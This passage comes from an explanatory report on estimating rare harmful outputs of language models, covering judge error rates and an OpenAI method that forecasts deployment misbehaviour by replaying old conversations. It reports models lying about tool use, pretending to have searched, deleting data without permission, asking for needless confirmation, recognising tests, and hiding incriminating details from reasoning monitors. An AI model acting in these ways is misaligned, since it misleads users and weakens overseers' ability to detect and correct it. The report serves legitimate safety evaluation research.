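The constant λ sets the weight given to the judge's labels, and the method chooses it to reduce the variance. With unlimited judged answers, the largest possible reduction equals the squared correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. In the example this is 0.8%, so the number of human labels needed falls only from 10 million to about 9.9 million. If the judge's false-positive rate were 1 in a million, the reduction would be about 81%, and 1.9 million human labels would be enough. The method avoids the worst errors of the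 standard correction, but a judge with many more false positives than true positives can reduce the variance only slightly.

### Judges that make more mistakes with some models

A developer who measures a judge's accuracy once can sometimes reuse the result for other models. Lee and colleagues show that the standard correction remains valid for a new set of answers if the judge's error rates depend only on whether an answer is good or bad. They also show that prediction-powered estimates can be biased when the labelled sample differs from the test set.

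The judge's error rate can also depend on which model wrote the answer. Beyer and colleagues reanalysed published StrongREJECT results for OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reading some figures off a graph. An automated judge rated 87.5% of o1's responses and 78.9% of Sonnet's as safe, a statistically significant difference. Human reviewers rated 92% and 90% as safe, and that difference was not significant.

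If the human and automated figures cover the same answers, the judge wrongly flagged at least 5% of o1's harmless answers and 12% of Sonnet's. At these false-positive rates, the judge's unchecked labels would be useless for measuring a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. Correcting both models' figures with o1's false-positive rate would also put Sonnet's harmful share at about 17%, while the human reviewers found 10%.

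Beyer and colleagues also compared two common judges, the StrongREJECT classifier and the HarmBench classifier, on 5,269,564 answers from 25 models under ten attacks. The gap between the resulting attack success rates varied by model and attack, reaching 25% for some attacks. Four models derived from Mistral 7B showed differences of up to 24%. The study had no human labels, so it can't show which judge was right when they disagreed, but at least one must have been wrong. Beyer and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new attack or defence check about 100 answers by hand. A check of that size would reveal a false-positive rate of 12% but would probably miss one of 1 in 1,000.

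Fiedler uses exam questions rather than harmful requests to show how badly a correction can fail when it is shared between models. He measures a judge's quality by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on those from Gemma 3 12B. A comparison that applied the same correction to both models put the wrong one ahead with high confidence.

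Fiedler recommends reporting this score for each model before trusting a corrected result. The judge in the table has a good score, 0.899, but even a small error in its estimated specificity can far exceed a harm rate of 1 in 100,000. If its false-positive rate were 0.0010 for one model and 0.0012 for another, using the first rate to correct both results would add about 2 in 10,000 to the second model's estimate, or 20 times the true rate.

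### Reading every flagged answer

Human review of every flagged answer works much better than the standard correction at low rates, because it removes the false positives instead of estimating their number. In the example, a test of about 11 million answers would produce roughly 11,000 flags, of which people would confirm about 100. Those 100 would give a relative error of about 10%, apart from any uncertainty in the sensitivity. Reading 11,000 answers is a lot of work, but far less than labelling 10 million. The reviewers also need a clear standard, since they too can wrongly label answers harmful.

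A second judge could reduce the work by checking the first judge's flags. If it wrongly confirms 1 in 100 of the false alarms, the combined false-positive rate falls to 1 in 100,000. The gain is smaller if both judges wrongly flag the same answers, and the second judge will also reject some harmful answers. The HarmBench classifier would have been a useful second judge in Biroli's check of hard requests, where only 2 of the 97 answers that Granite alone had flagged were harmful.

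After the review, the developer can estimate the true rate by multiplying the flagged rate by precision/recall, as Wang and colleagues do in SCARCE. Here precision is the share of flags that people confirm, and recall is the judge's sensitivity. The formula holds because flagged rate × precision and true rate × recall both equal the share of answers that are flagged and harmful.

The formula is exact, but precision depends on how common harm is. The judge in the table has a precision of 99.9% on a test set where half the answers are harmful, but only 0.9% when the true rate is 1 in 100,000. A developer who used the 99.9% figure at this lower rate would get an estimate 112 times too high.

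SCARCE takes its precision from labelled conversations and assumes that answers to ordinary users almost never score high. If a fraction η of users are attackers, Wang and colleagues calculate the relative error as

(1 − η)/η × (share of ordinary answers that score high) / (share of answers to attackers that score high)

In the earlier example, high scores were 1,000 times as common among answers to attackers as among answers to other users. The estimate was twice the true rate with 1 attacker per 1,000 users, and it would be 11 times the true rate with 1 per 10,000.

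The correction also has to match the type of attack, as the 42% underestimate for GCG-style jailbreaks showed. Wang and colleagues' margins of error for the recalibrated estimates are too narrow because they leave out the uncertainty in precision and recall.

### Harm that the judge misses

Reviewing the flagged answers can't reveal harm that the judge missed. This matters most after a run with no flags, when the judge's only possible errors are misses. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of 3/n on the flagged rate, which must be divided by the judge's sensitivity to get the limit on the true rate. If the judge catches half of all harmful answers, the limit doubles to 6/n. If it misses one kind of harm completely, the run provides no evidence about how often that kind occurs. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harm that judges fail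 to detect.

The judge's misses distort a success rate less when it is measured over many attempts at each request. If the judge misses half of the harmful answers at random, a success takes about twice as many attempts to register, but most requests that can elicit a harmful answer will eventually be counted as successes.

To measure the judge's sensitivity, a developer needs harmful answers labelled by people. A less safe copy of the target model can supply many of them, but the judge may detect these more easily than the target's own rare failures. The developer can also audit the answers that the judge didn't flag. Since nearly all of these are harmless, a stratified audit sorts them into groups and samples a larger share from the groups where misses are most likely.

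Suppose the judge leaves a million answers unflagged, giving 10,000 of them middling scores and the other 990,000 a score of zero. People read 1,000 from each group and find two harmful answers among those with middling scores, which suggests that the judge missed about 20 in that group. A simple random sample of 2,000 would include only about 20 answers with middling scores and would probably turn up no harmful answers.

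The audit gives much weaker information about the larger group, the 990,000 answers that scored zero. Finding no harmful answers in a sample of 1,000 leaves a 95% upper limit of about 3,000 harmful answers in the whole group. To lower that limit to 20, people would have to read about 150,000 answers and find none harmful.

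## OpenAI's simulation of a deployment before release

How often a deployed model misbehaves depends on what users ask, and a company whose chatbot is already in use has a record of that. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Marcus Williams and colleagues at OpenAI have an unreleased model answer messages from old ChatGPT conversations. They use the share of answers in which it misbehaves as a forecast of its deployment rate. After release, they compare the forecast with the rate in real traffic.

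### Replaying old conversations

The method has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and discard the rest.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next answer.
3. Run an automated audit of the new answers to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour and measure how often it occurs. That share is the forecast.
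5. After release, apply the same graders to the new model's real answers and compare the rates.

The simulation is plain Monte Carlo with realistic queries. It samples only one answer per conversation, which avoids the mistake of sampling many answers to a few queries.

The new model writes only one answer, continuing a conversation in which the old model wrote all the earlier ones. The simulation therefore can't show how users would respond to the new model, for example by rewording a request that it refused. Williams and colleagues say that in early experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

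The grader is another OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking, with separate instructions for each kind of misbehaviour. OpenAI uses the same grader for the forecast and the outcome, so false positives can inflate both equally. An accurate forecast shows that OpenAI can predict how often its grader will flag misbehaviour, which may differ from the true rate.

### What the forecasts covered

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four models were "Thinking" versions, which reason in writing before they answer.

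Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and temporary chats, which ChatGPT doesn't save to the user's history. Someone who planned to misuse the model might well prefer a temporary chat, so the measured rates may not hold for all of ChatGPT's traffic.

OpenAI tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve harmful content, such as harassment, extremism or help with violent crime. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing search results or falsely claiming to have finished a task, though some are merely annoying, such as asking for needless confirmation. For GPT-5.4, the measured rates ranged from about 2 to 322 per 100,000 answers.

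The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are the strongest test, because the researchers registered them publicly before they looked at the outcomes. They filed the first set on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and filed a second set on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the second set. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

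### How close were the forecasts?

The table shows seven of the 20 categories. The last column gives GPT-5.2's measured rate, which OpenAI would have forecast if it had assumed the rate would stay the same.

| Incidents per 100,000 answers | GPT-5.4, measured | GPT-5.4, simulated | GPT-5.2, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | 267.7 |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | 65.0 |
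| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 88.7 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 17.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | 11.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.9 |

The simulation predicted the rate of lying about tools very well, and that rate more than tripled between the two models. Its worst prediction was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as though it had searched for the answer. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. The simulation contained roughly three cases in about 200,000 conversations, and an accurate one would have contained about 70, so chance can't explain the difference.

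Over all three forecast deployments, the logarithms of the forecast and measured rates had a correlation of 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Any sensible forecast would have a high correlation, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others in every model. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 using the simulation as the forecast and 0.87 using GPT-5.2's old rates.

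The typical size of the errors was also about the same. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, the old rates were also off by a median factor of about 1.5.

The registered test used a different score. If m is the measured share of answers with some misbehaviour and f is the forecast, the loss is

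−[m × ln(f) + (1 − m) × ln(1 − f)]

The loss is smallest when f equals m, and it gives common behaviours much more weight than rare ones. The forecast was 2.5 times too low for fabricated facts and 3.5 times too low for extremism, but the error for fabricated facts added about 40 times as much to the loss.

The simulation had a lower loss than the old rates in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher. The researchers calculated that a method would do at least this well 66% of the time (p = 0.66) if the two forecasts were equally likely to come out ahead in each category. The test therefore did not support the claim that simulating a deployment forecasts better than assuming no change.

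### Adversarial prompts as a rival forecast

OpenAI's older safety test, Challenging Prompts, consists of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. It covers nine of the harmful-content categories. The prompts are deliberately difficult, so models fail on them far more often than in ordinary use. To forecast real failure rates from the test results, Williams and colleagues used data from the three earlier models. For each category, they fitted a line relating the logarithm of the test failure rate to the logarithm of the real rate.

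A forecast based on a line through only three points can easily be wrong. GPT-5.4 passed every challenging prompt about non-violent wrongdoing, and the line gave a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000. The simulation's forecast was 12.0, and the actual rate was 11.4.

The simulation beat these forecasts in six of the nine categories (p = 0.047, just below the usual threshold of 0.05). Williams and colleagues say this shouldn't count as confirmation, because they corrected two errors in the data after seeing the outcomes. The table shows how the results changed.

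| Version of the forecasts | Simulation against no change | Simulation against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Filed before release | Better in 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | Better in 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| Revised before anyone saw the outcomes | Better in 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | Better in 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| Corrected after the outcomes were known | Better in 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | Better in 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

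Only the forecasts in the first row were made before the release, and they did not clearly beat either rival. One later correction changed GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts from 74 per 100,000, a copying error, to 267.7. This correction accounts for essentially all of the change in average loss between the second and third rows of the first comparison, so the result of a test on 20 categories can evidently depend on one of them.

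### Predicting the direction of change

A developer may care more about whether a problem is about to get worse than about its exact rate. Williams and colleagues looked at the harmful-content categories across three successive releases, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. In 13 cases, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in seven (54%).

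The two methods' predictions differed in only five of the 13 cases, and the simulation was right in all five. Three of those five were for extremism. No model had failed any of the challenging prompts in that category, so Challenging Prompts predicted no change, which counts as a miss. In the ten cases outside extremism, the simulation was right in nine and Challenging Prompts in seven.

Nobody can know before a release which changes will be large. With small changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases (74%) and Challenging Prompts in 16 (59%). In its key points, The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the simulation correctly predicted 92% of error trends, without saying that this figure applies only to large changes.

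The same condition affects the comparison with the old rates. In the 11 categories where GPT-5.4's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was more accurate than the old rates in eight, but the old rates were by definition wrong by at least that factor in all 11. Where rates changed less, the simulation was more accurate in only three of nine categories. The simulation is therefore useful for warning of large changes, but it adds errors where little has changed.

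### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because users start asking different things, or because the test environment doesn't behave like the real product. Williams and colleagues separated the two causes after the release, when they could also replay GPT-5.4's own conversations. They compared three rates:

- GPT-5.4's simulated rate on GPT-5.2's conversations, which was the forecast
- GPT-5.4's simulated rate on its own conversations
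- GPT-5.4's real rate

The first two differ only in the conversations, so the gap between them comes from changes in what users asked and in the earlier answers. The last two involve the same kind of conversation, so the gap between them comes from the environment. The two errors multiply. If the changed conversations halve the forecast and the environment cuts it to a third, the forecast is a sixth of what it should be. If one error raises the forecast and the other lowers it, they partly cancel.

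Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the 21-fold error for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that generated answers differently from ChatGPT's own system. They have since fixed that software.

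This is encouraging for OpenAI, because engineers can improve a test environment more easily than they can predict what people will ask. But the result comes from successive versions of one product within a few months. Williams and colleagues warn that it provides little evidence about a release that lets users do something substantially new, for example with a new kind of tool.

Rates vary from week to week even with the same model. In the typical category, they varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although the largest changes came between models. Some of the weekly variation may have come from OpenAI's adjustments, such as new system prompts. The researchers sampled conversations from a long period to get a broad mix, but they now think using only the most recent ones might have been better.

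### Can the model tell that it is being tested?

A model that can recognise when it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, may behave better in a test than in real use. The measured rate of harmful output would then be too low, however many answers the test contained.

Williams and colleagues measured it for GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation looked like a test. They also used automated monitors to search the model's chain of thought (its written reasoning) for statements that it was being tested for alignment, and for any thoughts about how someone would grade or oversee it.

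| Share of conversations | Real use | Simulation | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% |
| Reasoning mentions grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8% to 76% |

The range in the second row is for alignment tests. The researchers found no such statements in tests of ability, such as mathematics problems.

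The model often recognized traditional tests by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests involved schoolwork or users trying out what it could do.

This is good evidence that replayed conversations look natural, but GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations that it had begun itself. In a real forecast, a new model continues conversations that an older model began, and a change of style halfway through could hint that the conversation is a test. The comparison also covers only what the model wrote, and a model could recognise a test without mentioning it.

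### Simulating tools for a coding agent

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model acts as an agent. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, may use tools hundreds of times in one task to read files, run programs or contact other computers. The files have usually changed by the time of the test. Testers also can't safely give an unreleased model access to live systems, because it could do the damage that the test is meant to forecast.

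OpenAI's researchers had another language model imitate the tools. They tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. They gave this second model the record of the original task, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only access to network services.

To check the simulation's realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four aids, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A more capable model might notice differences that GPT-5.4 missed.

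As a more direct check, OpenAI simulated GPT-5.4 on that model's own coding traffic. The simulated rates of misbehaviour only just agreed with the real ones within the margins of error. The simulation also predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

### A public version for outsiders

Researchers outside OpenAI can't see its users' conversations, but they can replay public ones. Williams and colleagues tested this with WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Volunteers got free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for letting researchers publish the transcripts. The team had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final answer in 100,000 of these conversations.

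Estimates based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. An outsider could use WildChat to learn roughly which problems are common, but not to detect a 50% increase in one of them.

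Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either, and OpenAI's graders rely on it to detect dishonesty. Without the reasoning, the average error for the misalignment categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference was not statistically significant. WildChat may also suit OpenAI's models better than other companies' models, because its conversations were with earlier OpenAI models.

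### Behaviours too rare to appear

A simulation can find only what happens in the conversations it replays. OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages would contain one case on average.

Finding a new kind of misbehaviour takes more cases than measuring a known one, because the audit has to recognise a pattern. Williams and colleagues had registered a prediction that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misalignment in about 0.003% of its answers or more. They planned to check this by auditing about 700,000 real conversations after the release. The threshold follows from three assumptions:

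- The audit notices any new behaviour that appears at least ten times.
- There are at most ten new behaviours to find.
- The chance of missing any behaviour above the threshold should be at most 5%, or 0.5% for each of the ten.

A behaviour that appears 20 times on average has a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. Twenty cases in 700,000 is 0.0029%, or about 1 in 35,000. That rate is nearly seven times the limit the rule of three would give for one known behaviour and a perfect judge.

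The audit found no new behaviour, but at 3 billion answers a day, a behaviour just below the threshold would occur about 86,000 times daily. The simulation before release was smaller than the later audit. With 200,000 conversations, the same assumptions give a threshold of 1 in 10,000.

The assumption that the audit finds any behaviour that appears in ten cases has little support so far. Williams and colleagues show that an audit of simulated conversations would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, where it first appeared, but this is one fairly common behaviour that they already knew about. The forecast for GPT-5.4 shows how an audit could fail. If calculator hacking had been new in that model, the simulation would have contained only about three cases, too few to rely on the audit finding it, even though the real rate was well above the threshold.

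The researchers give the example of a much rarer failure, a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including one. They suggest that future versions could sample risky conversations more often and then correct for the imbalance, a form of importance sampling, but they have not yet tried it.

As a hypothetical example of what this could achieve, suppose a filter flags 0.1% of conversations as risky, and these account for 90% of the failures.

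| | Risky conversations | All others |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real traffic | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| True failure rate | 9 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| Conversations simulated | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Failures expected in the simulation | 45 | 0.005 |

The failure rate in the risky half would be about 9 in 100,000. Multiplying that by the group's 0.1% share of traffic gives 9 in 100 million, close to the true total of 10 in 100 million. A million conversations chosen at random would probably have contained no failures.

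The estimate is weakest for the larger group, as it is in a stratified audit of a judge's misses. Finding no failures in 500,000 of that group's conversations would only put its failure rate below 6 in a million, 60 times the true overall rate. The method also can't estimate the rate of failures that only a new feature makes possible, because nobody used that feature in the old conversations.

### Forecasts published since

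OpenAI has continued to publish such forecasts in its system cards. In the card for GPT-5.5, it estimated rates of harmful content by replaying GPT-5.4's conversations. Comparing these estimates with the outcomes would have been a second test of forecasts published before a release, but according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the simulation software had changed too much by July for a fair comparison. OpenAI said it would prioritize such checks for future cards.

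For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, OpenAI compared two simulations with each other instead of comparing one with real traffic. It replayed the same kind of conversations with GPT-5.5 and with Sol, so errors that affect both models equally should cancel. In the GPT-5.4 study, for example, the simulated harassment rates were 37.6 per 100,000 answers for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, while the real rates were 56.0 and 63.4. Multiplying GPT-5.2's real rate by the ratio of the two simulated rates gives a forecast of 54.4 for GPT-5.4, which is much closer to the real rate than 36.5. Over the nine categories with published figures, however, this correction would have reduced the average error only from a factor of about 1.5 to about 1.4.

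OpenAI forecast that Sol would produce about as much harmful content as GPT-5.5 overall, with 40% more disallowed sexual content and about 40% fewer bad answers on mental health. It counted a change as significant at p < 0.1 and did not adjust for the number of categories, so up to one category in ten could appear significant by chance even if the models were identical.

The company also checked the simulation on GPT-5.5, whose real rates it already knew. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. This check can reveal a faulty environment before a release, but it can't show how users will respond to the new model.

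OpenAI simulated its staff's coding tasks and predicted that Sol would more often take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without permission. The closest thing to a later confirmation came when OpenAI monitored its staff's real use of Sol and saw increases of similar size, though it gave no figures for the comparison.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's continuations as seriously misaligned, compared with 73 of Sol's, a reduction of 53%. Counts this small are consistent with a reduction of about 30% to 70%.

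Evaluation awareness was a bigger problem here than in the ChatGPT study. Astra's reasoning showed signs of it in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. The original traffic came from several models, so its figure isn't directly comparable. When OpenAI excluded all tasks in which either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. OpenAI gives more weight to its realism test, in which a judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 42.6% of the time.

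Excluding those tasks removes only the cases where a model wrote down its suspicion. OpenAI also found that Astra can control its written reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating details in it. The monitor relies on that reasoning, so some of the drop in flags could come from misbehaviour that became harder to detect. This is less likely for highly destructive actions, which OpenAI's tests suggest a monitor could usually recognise without the reasoning.
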